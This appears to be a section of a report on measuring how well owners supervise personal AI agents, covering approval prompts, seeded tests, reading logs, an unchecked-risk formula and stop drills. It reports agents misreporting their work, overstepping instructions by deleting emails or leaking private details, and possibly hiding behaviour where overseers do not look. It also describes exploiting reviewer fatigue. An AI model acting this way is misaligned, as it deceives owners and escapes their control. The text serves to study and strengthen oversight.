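An owner can check the log for nominal approval before planting any tests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on how banks might certify their agents, proposes that a bank should not classify an agent as supervised just because its settings require human approval. The log should also show that reviewers take time over their answers and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If it shows that they consistently accept by reflex, the bank should classify the agent as one that works alone and asks for help only when it needs it. The draft gives no results from trying this, but a private owner can calculate their own review times and how often they edit or reject proposals.

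The most useful measure is the delay before the owner answers, which the log already records. Adults read about four words a second, so a 40-word prompt takes about ten seconds to read. An owner who approves it after two seconds can't have read it. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action took about eight seconds for each. A long delay is harder to interpret, because the owner may have been doing something else. The owner should therefore report the share of consequential approvals given too quickly for them to have read the prompt, rather than the average delay.

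Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, and whether reviewers take longer over more complex actions. If the owner approves a €900 transfer as quickly as a calendar lookup, the amount probably didn't affect the answer. Mouse movements provide similar evidence, though few owners will want to record them. Jenkins et al. found that people who answered in the middle of a task moved faster and more directly to the button.

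The refusal rate is weaker evidence, and so is the edit rate, which is the share of prompts where the owner changes something before approving. An edit to a recipient or an amount proves that the owner read at least that part of the prompt. But if the owner never edits or refuses, that proves little, because the agent may have got everything right.

### Planting test prompts

None of these figures shows whether the owner would have stopped a harmful action. To find out, the owner needs a seeded test. Hsu and colleagues recommend one for banks, in which someone periodically injects harmless but materially wrong actions and intercepts them before they take effect. Mitchell and colleagues call such planted errors "canaries". A private owner could run a seeded test as follows.

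1. Collect stand-ins that resemble the agent's real consequential prompts, with one important detail wrong: a bill with a changed account number, a private letter addressed to a colleague, or the deletion of the wrong photo folder.
2. Make each one harmless even if something fails. The account should be one that can't receive money, the address should be a spare one of the owner's, and the folder should be a copy.
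3. Have a small program outside the agent's control display the test prompt, record the answer and discard it, so that neither yes nor no reaches the agent. The genuine prompt should appear afterward.
4. Let the program decide by chance when to plant a test.
5. Count the refusals. If the owner refuses a test prompt, the program should immediately reveal that it was a test, because the owner might otherwise shut down a healthy agent. It should keep the misses secret until the end.
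6. Compare the catch rate with the refusal rate for ordinary prompts. An owner who refuses 15% of the tests and 15% of everything else hasn't detected anything.

The result will be imprecise if there are few tests. An owner who catches 3 of 20 has a measured catch rate of 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 36%. This is the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula. With *p* for the measured catch rate, *n* for the number of tests and *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

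(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Tests | Caught | Measured catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 20 | 3 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 40 | 6 | 15% | 7% to 29% |
| 100 | 15 | 15% | 9% to 23% |
| 200 | 30 | 15% | 11% to 21% |

*How precisely a seeded test measures the catch rate.*

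Twenty tests are enough to tell a reviewer who misses most harmful actions from one who catches most of them, which is usually what an owner needs to know. It takes about 100 to estimate the reviewer's catch rate to within about seven percentage points. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of mistakes the owner planted, so someone who notices wrong account numbers may still overlook wrong dates.

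### Tests that the owner doesn't expect

Unlike Anthropic's testers, an owner who plants their own tests knows that a dangerous command is coming and may read more carefully as a result, though there are several ways to reduce this problem.

A friend can write the stand-ins, or a separate language model can write 100 of them, from which the program draws 20 at random. The owner then never sees the list and can't recognize an item from it. The program should also decide at random, with the same probability at every prompt, whether to plant a test, so that the owner can't predict the next test from the time since the last one. If it planted exactly two tests a week, an owner who had caught both by Wednesday could relax until Sunday.

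Tests should also be rare, or the owner will soon start looking for them. The owner in the invented example sees 300 prompts a week. With a 1-in-15 chance of a test at each prompt, 20 tests would take only a week, but the owner would see about three wrong prompts a day. With a 1-in-150 chance, the owner would get about two tests a week and reach 20 in about ten weeks. Reaching 100 at that rate would take almost a year, so most owners should settle for 20 and accept the wide interval.

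The owner will still expect tests to some degree, so a ten-week trial probably overstates how careful they are the rest of the time. Running the tests permanently avoids this, because the vigilance they produce becomes part of the owner's normal supervision.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such indicators are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. An owner who wants to score better on answer delay can wait ten seconds and then press yes without reading. Planted tests are harder to game, but an owner could score perfectly by refusing everything, so reports of the result should always include the refusal rate for ordinary prompts.

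The agent should have no access to the results. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent able to predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could hide problematic behavior there. A file of the tests the overseer missed, with the time of each, would let the agent make that prediction.

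## Share of outputs read afterward

An owner who approves a bad action, or never gets a prompt for it, can still catch it by reading what the agent did. In the invented week, the owner opens the reports from 100 of the 400 runs (25%). That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the owner read and when.

### The product, the summary and the record

Suppose the owner asks the agent to book a table for their father's birthday. Afterward, the owner can look at the product (the booking itself), the summary (the agent's message about what it did), or the record (the log of tool calls that the program keeps while the agent works).

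An agent can produce the right output and still do something wrong along the way. If it mentions the father's heart condition to get a quiet table, the booking confirmation won't show it. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, tested for such side effects in a simulation where businesses and people replied to the agent. Some tasks tempted the agent to contact someone the user hadn't approved or to pass on private details. OpenClaw achieved the goal in 65% of runs on these tasks, but only 50% of runs achieved it without a violation. Roughly a quarter of its successful runs therefore included a violation that a user who read only the output could easily miss. Olieslagers and colleagues work for a company that makes a competing assistant, and they designed these tasks to provoke violations, so the rate in ordinary use is probably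 lower.

Some owners check only the finished product. The owner of MJ Rathbun, for example, read the agent's blog instead of its messages. Olieslagers and colleagues used a better check for grading, searching every mailbox and business record for changes the task didn't call for. An owner whose agent made a booking could likewise check the sent folder and the bank account as well as the booking.

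A different weakness of the summary is that the agent chooses what goes into it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final summaries with their tool calls in 5,115 coding sessions from the SWE-chat data. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to about 9% of the actions. Most of these omissions are probably harmless, since readers rarely need a list of every file the agent opened, but the study didn't measure how often summaries leave out consequential actions.

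Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent strayed from its stated plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. A summary may thus be least reliable when the agent has improvised. They also found unsupported claims, such as "All tests pass" in a session where the agent had run no tests. They couldn't estimate how common such claims are, because the language model they used to judge claims agreed with human coding only 56% of the time.

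In 20,574 coding sessions, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*) found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. That share grew over time, even as the episodes became rarer overall. The data exclude misreports that developers didn't notice. Agents misreport other kinds of work too. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts and could run commands, and in several cases an agent reported that a task was complete when the state of the system showed it wasn't.

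The record is the only one of the three that the agent doesn't compose. According to *HANSEL* (2026), which proposes a tool for checking web agents, users can verify a summary only by going back to what the agent did. People seem to catch somewhat more when they can see the steps. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), two of the six people who saw the steps of one finished task laid out as a workflow found the error in it, while nobody who reviewed the task through a chat did. The benefit was also modest in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), where people decided whether to approve an agent's next action before it happened. They approved 43% of unsafe proposals when the display focused on the action, and 33% when they also had a chronological log.

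The drawback is time. In the *AgentGUI* (2026) study, eight people looked up facts in the records of Hermes Agent. They needed 145 seconds per question with the program's own dashboard and 90 seconds with a new interface. At that rate, checking one fact about each of the 100 consequential actions in the invented week would take about four hours with the dashboard or two and a half with the new interface.

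### Reviewers who checked and still missed the defect

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well people review an agent's finished work. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one that visibly failed the automatic checks, and one with a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a requirement. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

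They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, or 39%.

| Task | Silent defect | Defects fixed | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| Build a roster for each class | Drops members who attend several classes | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
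| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps the request listed first instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

*Silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.*

The share of defects fixed varied ninefold between tasks, but confidence hardly varied. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. Seeing their results after the first round didn't make their confidence more accurate, although they fixed more defects in the second round (51%, up from 28%).

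Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioral oversight is what they visibly did to check, such as inspecting code or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. Participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases, but they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. They produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases and recognized it in 30. They fixed the defect in 26 of those 30 cases, and in two more by other routes.

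The largest drop was therefore between the number of participants who checked something and the number who checked the right thing. Many participants reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to check its own code. An owner who asks their agent "Did that go OK?" is similarly relying on the agent to check its own work.

The 39% applies to small programming tasks with defects that the researchers chose, and at least one participant put in less effort because the stakes seemed low. Owners may do better with their own affairs, because knowledge of the subject seems to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

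### Reviewing an agent's steps

Personal agents do much of their work on the web. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Magentic-UI's display lists the agent's steps, with screenshots and short summaries in between.

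In the first study, participants ran the agent on three tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant believed the step-by-step text, which showed three items in the cart when there were only two. Such text is partly the agent's own description, so an owner who wants the record should look at the tool calls and their results.

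The second study compared three ways of condensing the agent's steps. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of the process, 52% with a cited summary, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the ranking is tentative. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart emphasized the process most.

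For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the original display and linked each entry to the relevant step. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when participants missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

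*Results of the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.*

The difference in accuracy is two more correct judgments out of 48, which could easily be chance. The gain in speed is also uncertain with so few people. The rise in confidence among people who had missed an error is the largest effect and a troubling one. The researchers suggest that the display's green check marks may have contributed, since every requirement listed as met in the agent's own account got one.

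### How to log reading

An opened report is only weak evidence that the owner checked anything. They may have tapped the notification to clear it, or read the first line and stopped. Even if they read every word, they may have read only the agent's summary. The log should show whether the owner opened the product, the summary or the record. Heartbeat runs need particular care because OpenClaw doesn't deliver their results by default, so the owner has to look for them.

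Time spent reading is better evidence. As with approval prompts, a very short time shows that the owner didn't read the text, but a long time is weaker evidence that they did. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it. The task with the lowest success rate also took longer on average than the one with the highest. Reading times are therefore comparable only between similar reports.

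A follow-up question is stronger evidence that the owner read the agent's report if it mentions a detail, such as "Why did you write to Anna's work address?" The owner can't have asked that without reading at least part of the report, but could make a general request to double-check without reading any of it. An owner who asks nothing may still have read the report and had no questions.

Owners can also rate how thoroughly they checked, on a scale from 1 to 5. Dissanayake and colleagues found that these ratings were useless for comparing people but informative about one person over time. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed another, and their thoroughness ratings averaged 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. Thoroughness is a better thing to rate than confidence, because participants were about equally confident whether or not they had found the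 defect.

### Reading in time

Reading an output afterward prevents harm only while the owner can still undo its effect. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary apps, classifies actions as reversible, compensatable (a second action can offset them) or irreversible (such as a completed financial settlement). A wrong email is compensatable because the owner can send a correction, but it still counts as unchecked.

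The chance of reading in time depends on how long the owner can undo the action, *U*, and on the time between readings, *R*. If the action is equally likely to happen at any hour and the owner reads everything at regular intervals, then:

chance of reading in time = *U* ÷ *R*, or 100% if *U* is longer than *R*

When actions can be undone for six hours, an owner who reads once a day will catch 25% of them in time. Reading twice a day raises this to 50%. The owner can also lengthen *U*, for instance by holding the agent's emails in the outbox until 9:00, or schedule a cron job to finish just before they usually read.

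For an email sent immediately, *U* is close to zero, so no reading schedule will help. Such actions need a prompt or a delay. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) similarly sorts agents' actions into five classes by what the user could restore or compensate for, and its software asks the user before actions in three of them by default. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep running, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. Irreversible actions were rare in Anthropic's sample, but a reversible action still goes unchecked if the owner reads about it too late.

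In the invented week, the owner reads about 20 of the 50 unprompted consequential actions (40%), but only 10 (20%) in time to undo them. The share of runs whose reports the owner opened, 25%, is a poor guide to either figure. Opening the reports of another 200 heartbeats in which nothing consequential happened would raise that share to 75%, though the owner would have checked no more consequential actions. If the owner instead opened the same 100 reports sooner, the share would stay at 25%, but they might read about up to 20 actions in time. The measure to report is therefore the share of unprompted consequential actions that the owner read about while they could still undo them.

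The 10 actions that the owner read about too late belong in a separate count, because late reading still has some value. The owner can apologize, dispute a charge, warn someone or correct the instruction that caused the mistake. If a cron job emails the wrong person twice a day, an owner who notices and fixes it after the first day prevents 12 of the week's 14 emails.

Mistakes are easier to repair if the log links each action to the information it was based on, as *Always-On Agents* recommends. An owner who finds a false phone number in MEMORY.md can then look up every message the agent sent to that number.

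### What to read when there isn't time for everything

An owner who can't read everything should read about every consequential action and a random sample of the remaining runs.

1. Every day, have a small program outside the agent's control list the new consequential actions from the record, with the recipient, the amount and the time until which the owner can undo each one.
2. Read the whole list, starting with the actions that will soon be impossible to undo.
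3. At the end of the week, have the program draw 30 runs at random from those without a consequential action. The agent shouldn't be able to predict which ones.
4. For each of these runs, write down what should be true, such as which folder the agent was supposed to tidy, before opening anything. Then check it in the record, and read the agent's summary last.
5. If a run contains a problem, read the other runs from the same cron job or with the same kind of trigger.

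Both user studies support writing down the requirements first, because people in them often checked whatever was in front of them and overlooked what could have gone wrong.

A sample of 30 is less reassuring than it may seem. If a share *q* of runs contains a problem and the owner reads *n* runs at random, the chance of seeing at least one problem is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If 2% of runs have problems and the owner reads a sample of 30, the chance of catching at least one problem is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%, even if they recognize every problem they see. If they recognize only a share *r*, then *q* × *r* replaces *q* in the formula. The table uses the 39% from *Looks Fine to Me* as an example, though an owner's rate could be quite different.

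| Runs read | Chance if the owner recognizes every problem | Chance if the owner recognizes 39% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 8% |
| 30 | 45% | 21% |
| 60 | 70% | 37% |
| 100 | 87% | 54% |
| 150 | 95% | 69% |

*Chance of finding at least one problem when 2% of runs contain one.*

If all 30 runs are fine, the owner can't conclude that problems are rare. Even if the owner recognizes every problem in the runs they read, a problem rate of almost 10% would produce a clean sample of 30 about one time in twenty. Pooling the weekly samples helps, since after five weeks the owner will have read 150 runs.

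Sampling works best for faults that recur. If only one of 300 runs contains a problem, a sample of 30 has a 10% chance of including it, so the owner must rely on the daily list to catch a one-off harmful action. The sample can also test the grading used to make that list. If one of the 30 supposedly harmless runs sent a message or changed a cron job, the program that makes the list is missing consequential actions, and the owner should correct it before trusting the next list.

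## Which measure tracks the risk of unchecked action

A harmful action gets past the owner if they don't stop it at a prompt and don't read about it in time to undo it. The risk therefore depends on how many actions the owner is prompted about or reads about in time, and on how often they recognize harm when they look. A short formula combines these quantities and is the standard for judging the four measures.

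### The formula

For each consequential action in the log, imagine a harmful action in its place. The chance that it would get past the owner is:

chance that harm would pass = (1 − *a* × *c*) × (1 − *t* × *d*)

- *a* is 1 if an approval prompt appeared for the action, and 0 if not.
- *c* is the owner's catch rate at prompts.
- *t* is 1 if the owner read about the action while they could still undo it, and 0 if not.
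- *d* is the owner's catch rate on reading, meaning the share of harmful actions they would recognize and undo after reading about them in time.

If there was no prompt and the owner read nothing in time, both factors are 1 and the harm is certain to pass. If there was a prompt and the owner also read in time, the owner had two chances to stop the harm, so the probability that it passes is the product of the probabilities of missing it each time.

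The average over all consequential actions is the expected share that goes unchecked. Since paying a stranger is worse than moving an appointment, the owner can also give each action a weight *w* for severity:

unchecked share = sum of (*w* × chance that harm would pass) ÷ sum of *w*

One could base the weights on the twelve classes of action that Hsu and colleagues propose for banks. In their scheme, drafts are fully reversible, messages to outsiders are hard to reverse, and payments are irreversible. The last class, creating more agents or giving them credentials, can amplify a mistake.

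Any set of weights is partly subjective. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model judge 125 coding-agent actions from the viewpoints of three imaginary reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Real people may disagree more or less than this, but an owner who reports a weighted figure should also report the unweighted one.

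### What the formula assumes

The formula uses one catch rate for all prompts and one for all readings, although owners surely notice some mistakes more easily than others. It treats every consequential action as equally likely to be the harmful one, but someone trying to manipulate the agent would target a time or a tool without prompts. It also leaves out live interruptions, automated reviewers, and standing rules that fix a recipient or an amount.

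The two checks are also assumed to fail independently, which is probably too optimistic because the same person makes both. If an owner catches 13.6% of harmful actions at prompts and 50% when reading the report, and the checks are independent, 43.2% of harmful actions get past both. If the owner is instead alert on half the days, catching 27.2% at prompts and everything in the report, and too tired to catch anything on the other half, the average catch rates are the same but 50% of harmful actions get past both checks. A mistake that is hard to see has the same effect, since an owner who overlooks a wrong account number in the prompt may well overlook it again in the report.

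### The invented week

The table applies the formula to the invented week. The catch rate at prompts is 13.6%, from Anthropic's seeded test, and the 50% catch rate for reading is an assumption. The owner doesn't go back to read about actions they have already approved.

| What happened | Consequential actions | Chance that harm would pass | Expected number unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner approved a prompt | 50 | 86.4% | 43.2 |
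| No prompt; the owner read about it in time | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| No prompt; the owner read about it too late | 10 | 100% | 10.0 |
| No prompt; the owner never read about it | 30 | 100% | 30.0 |
| Total | 100 | | 88.2 |

*The formula applied to the invented week, with every action weighted equally.*

From the log, the owner seems to have approved or read about 70 of the 100 consequential actions, which leaves 30 unchecked. The formula gives 88.2 unchecked actions. Most of the difference, 43.2 of the 58.2 actions, comes from counting every approval as a check in the log-based figure.

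An agent can have an unchecked share of 88.2% and still be unlikely to cause harm in any given week. If one consequential action in 1,000 is harmful, this agent takes about five harmful actions a year, and four or five of them go unchecked.

Severity weights can change the result considerably. Suppose five of the actions are payments with a weight of 10, and the other 95 have a weight of 1. The weighted share is 91.9% if the owner never read about the payments, and 76.3% if the payments are among the ten actions the owner read about in time.

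### More prompts or more reading

An owner who wants a lower figure could ask for prompts before all 100 consequential actions, or read about all 50 unprompted ones in time. The table shows both options for several values of *d*. The third row assumes that the extra prompts lower the catch rate to 5%, the rate Anthropic's testers had after 50 or more prompts.

| | *d* = 10% | *d* = 25% | *d* = 50% | *d* = 75% | *d* = 90% |
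|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The week as it was | 92.2% | 90.7% | 88.2% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Prompts for all 100, catch rate stays at 13.6% | 85.5% | 84.2% | 82.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Prompts for all 100, catch rate falls to 5% | 94.1% | 92.6% | 90.3% | 87.9% | 86.5% |
| Timely reading of all 50 unprompted actions | 88.2% | 80.7% | 68.2% | 55.7% | 48.2% |

*Share of consequential actions that go unchecked.*

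These figures illustrate the formula and don't estimate any real agent's risk. At *d* = 50%, prompting for everything lowers the unchecked share by six percentage points if the owner stays as attentive as before. If the catch rate drops below about 7%, the unchecked share is higher than at the start, even though the owner decides on twice as many consequential actions. Once *d* exceeds about 16%, reading lowers the unchecked share more than prompting at a steady catch rate does.

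A fall to 5% is a pessimistic assumption if the owner adds only 50 prompts to the 300 they already get. It becomes more plausible if the software can't single out consequential actions. Prompting for every action in the scheduled runs, for example, would add 760 prompts a week, many of them at night.

Turan simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of prompts, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each additional prompt until it reaches 20%. When the decline began after 25 prompts, 57% of dangerous actions got through if the reviewer saw all 125 actions, compared with 42% if software sent the reviewer the riskiest 64% and allowed the rest. An attacker could exploit the decline by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the software sent most routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the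 malicious one approved 40% of the time.

Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumed decline and is not a finding about people. The assumption may even overstate how well people review, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands on average than the simulated reviewer does when exhausted.

Better prompts help more than additional ones, up to a point. If the owner in the invented week caught half of the harmful actions at prompts, the unchecked share would fall to 70%. Catching all of them at prompts would still leave 45% unchecked, because half of the consequential actions have no prompt.

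### Owners with equal scores and different risks

None of the four measures tracks the risk perfectly, even in the improved versions from the earlier sections. For each measure, the table shows two owners with the same score but different unchecked shares. Each agent takes 100 consequential actions, and the catch rates are 13.6% and 50% unless the table gives others.

| Score that both owners share | What differs | Unchecked, first owner | Unchecked, second owner |
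|---|---|---|---|
| One message a day, no prompts | The first reads about every action in time; the second reads nothing | 50% | 100% |
| 40% of consequential actions in scheduled runs, 50 prompts | The first reads about those 40 actions in time; the second reads nothing | 73.2% | 93.2% |
| 50% of consequential actions approved beforehand, 10 others read in time | The first catches 60% of harmful actions at prompts; the second catches 5% | 65% | 92.5% |
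| 50 prompts, all unprompted actions read in time | The first catches 90% of harmful actions on reading; the second catches 10% | 48.2% | 88.2% |

*Four pairs of imaginary owners.*

The size of each difference depends on the invented figures, so it can't be used to rank the measures. A better way to rank them is by what else someone would need to know to tell the two owners apart. Someone using approvals or timely reading would need only the owner's catch rate, but someone using message times or triggers would need a record of what the owner read, which is a different measure.

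### How the measures compare

| Measure | What it tracks | What it misses | How easily an owner can game it | Who can obtain the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between human messages | How long the owner goes without writing | Silent reading; how much the agent does in the gap | Very easily, by typing "ok" now and then | The owner, from the transcript |
| Share of consequential actions in scheduled runs | How much the agent does when nobody has just asked for anything | Whether anyone checks those actions | Easily, by typing "go" in place of a cron job | The owner, from the program's records; outsiders can only guess from timestamps |
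| Share of consequential actions approved beforehand | How many actions the owner had a chance to refuse | Whether the owner looked | Easily, by approving unread; a seeded test exposes this | The owner; the maker of the program, if it collects such data |
| Share of unprompted consequential actions read in time | How many actions the owner had a chance to undo | Whether the owner would notice a mistake | Fairly easily, by opening records without reading them | Only the owner, and only with extra logging |

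*The four measures compared.*

Model providers are less able than the owner to measure how long an agent runs unsupervised. Anthropic, for example, can't reliably group requests to its public API into sessions, so it can't tell how long a personal agent using the API has run without its owner.

Someone could also alter the owner's data. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) examined OpenClaw's March 2026 code and found that it kept audit logs in an ordinary folder, whereas the paper's standard calls for logs that nobody can change afterward. This matters little to an owner who only wants to know the truth, but other people have no reason to trust a figure from such a log.

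Timely reading is the best measure for an agent whose actions can mostly be undone. Each additional action that the owner reads about in time lowers the expected number of unchecked actions by *d*, or 0.5 in the example, while each additional prompt lowers it by *c*, or 0.136. Nobody has measured both rates for the same person. The participants who fixed 39% of silent defects in finished code did better than Anthropic's testers at prompts, but the tasks were too different to show which rate is higher.

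The share of actions approved beforehand ranks second. It ranks first for an agent that mostly sends emails and makes payments, because reading about those afterward is too late to stop them.

The third measure is the share of consequential actions that happen in scheduled runs. It shows the owner where checks are most likely to be missing, though it doesn't measure checking itself. The count has to come from actual runs, not the settings. In *Agents of Chaos*, heartbeats and cron jobs often failed to fire, and people then restarted jobs or told the agent to check its email, so many actions that looked autonomous were prompted by a person.

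Time between human messages tracks this risk least well, because the risk can be at any level whether the person is silent or sends messages steadily. The gap is informative only when compared with how long the agent can safely be left alone, and model benchmarks don't provide that limit. Zhu and Cai warn against substituting the time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can go unattended.

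### Approving each action or being able to intervene

The formula does not count whether an owner is nearby and ready to step in. Anthropic would consider this a serious omission, since it holds that oversight depends on being in a position to intervene. It advises against making people approve every action, arguing that this would create friction without necessarily making anything safer. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes one alternative, in which the user reviews and edits a whole plan in advance and can still interrupt while the agent carries it out.

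The agent can also involve the person by stopping to ask a question. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and as tasks got harder, it asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic admits that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way developers now build agents pushes people out of that position. An agent produces more than a person can follow, and the person also has their own work to do. Because they do the task themselves less often, they gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes and are badly prepared when something rare and serious happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

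They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine evaluate results, whereas people using an agent have to authorize actions while a plan is already under way. Passi and Singh (2026) add in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents act quickly across many systems, so a small mistake can spread before anyone reacts.

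Neither side trusts a long series of approval prompts, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds that oversight of single actions is "already showing strain". The two sides disagree about whether a person who stops approving each action can still intervene.

The evidence so far doesn't settle which measure tracks the risk. Anthropic's main argument is that experienced users interrupt more often, but its data come from programming, where people can run the result to see if it works. Anthropic concedes that users' behavior may change more slowly or in another way where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research about other kinds of automation and on developers' own reports. One of Anthropic's findings could support either view. Between August and December 2025, its staff's average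 number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These averages don't show whether the agent needed less help or the staff paid less attention.

For a personal agent, Anthropic's standard is more sensible, but an owner shouldn't assume they meet it. Most owners can't intervene at 3 a.m. An owner can check whether they meet the standard during the day by repeating the seeded tests every few months. If the catch rate holds up while the owner approves fewer actions, they can still recognize harm. If it falls, Mitchell and colleagues are right, at least about that owner.

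### Time to stop a running agent

An owner who relies on intervening also needs to know how long it takes to stop the agent, which none of the four measures covers. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her emails. In her post, which Willison reproduced, she wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the deletions ended only when she killed all the processes on that computer.

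Time to stop is the time from the first harmful action until the agent can take no more. It includes noticing the problem, reaching a control that works, and waiting for the program to stop. If an agent takes a harmful action every ten seconds, and its owner takes two minutes to notice, another minute to reach the computer, and ten seconds waiting for the program, the agent takes about 19 harmful actions. At night the owner may not notice for hours, so only the program's own limits apply. OpenClaw's ten-minute limit for heartbeat runs would allow about 60 such actions.

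The formula can't show this because it treats each action separately. It estimates whether a harmful action gets through, while time to stop determines how many more follow.

An owner can measure the second and third parts with a drill:

1. Tell the agent to add one line at a time to a test file, each with the current time, until someone stops it.
2. Set an alarm for a random moment. When it rings, stop the agent with whatever is at hand.
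3. Count the lines that the agent added after the alarm.
4. Wait for the next heartbeat and the next cron job, to see whether the agent starts again.
5. Repeat the drill away from home, with only a phone.

The fourth step matters because stopping a run doesn't switch off the triggers. The legal study *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) identifies this as a general difficulty with agents, because stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

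Having a way to stop a system doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it. Perez had two language models classify reported incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213 in which AI was central. In 972 of them, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was going on. In 340 of those cases, a stop was available but unused. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but someone would first have had to create the technical means or the legal authority. Overall, the legal authority was usually what was missing, but for agentic systems it was mostly the technical means. In the 241 incidents where the system was stopped, only 32 of the stops came from a built-in cutoff.

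These figures are rough, since the two models' initial judgments of whether a stop was feasible matched in only about 60% of incidents. The incidents also include self-driving cars and software used by courts, so the figures don't show how often owners fail to stop a personal agent.

An owner needs limits that work when nobody is watching the agent. Hsu and colleagues argue that, in banks, an agent whose actions nobody approves in the moment may be safer than one with an unreliable human fallback, provided it has a tested safe state in which it halts and the damage stays bounded. For a personal agent, a cap of three outgoing emails a night would serve a similar purpose.

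### Automated review

An automated reviewer can stop harmful actions at any hour, so it should lower the risk figure. It shouldn't change the figure for human supervision, because the owner does nothing more than before. The risk figure needs a third factor:

chance that harm would pass = (1 − *a* × *c*) × (1 − *t* × *d*) × (1 − *v* × *g*)

Here *v* is 1 if an automated reviewer examined the action, and *g* is the reviewer's catch rate.

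In Anthropic's seeded test, the automated reviewer caught 89% of the dangerous commands. Suppose the owner in the invented week has a reviewer that does as well on all 100 consequential actions. The testers caught few of the commands that the reviewer missed, so the two checks aren't independent. The calculation should therefore use the share of dangerous commands that got past both the reviewer and the testers, which was 110 of 1,053.

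| | Unchecked by the owner | Unchecked by owner and software together |
|---|---|---|
| No automated reviewer | 88.2% | 88.2% |
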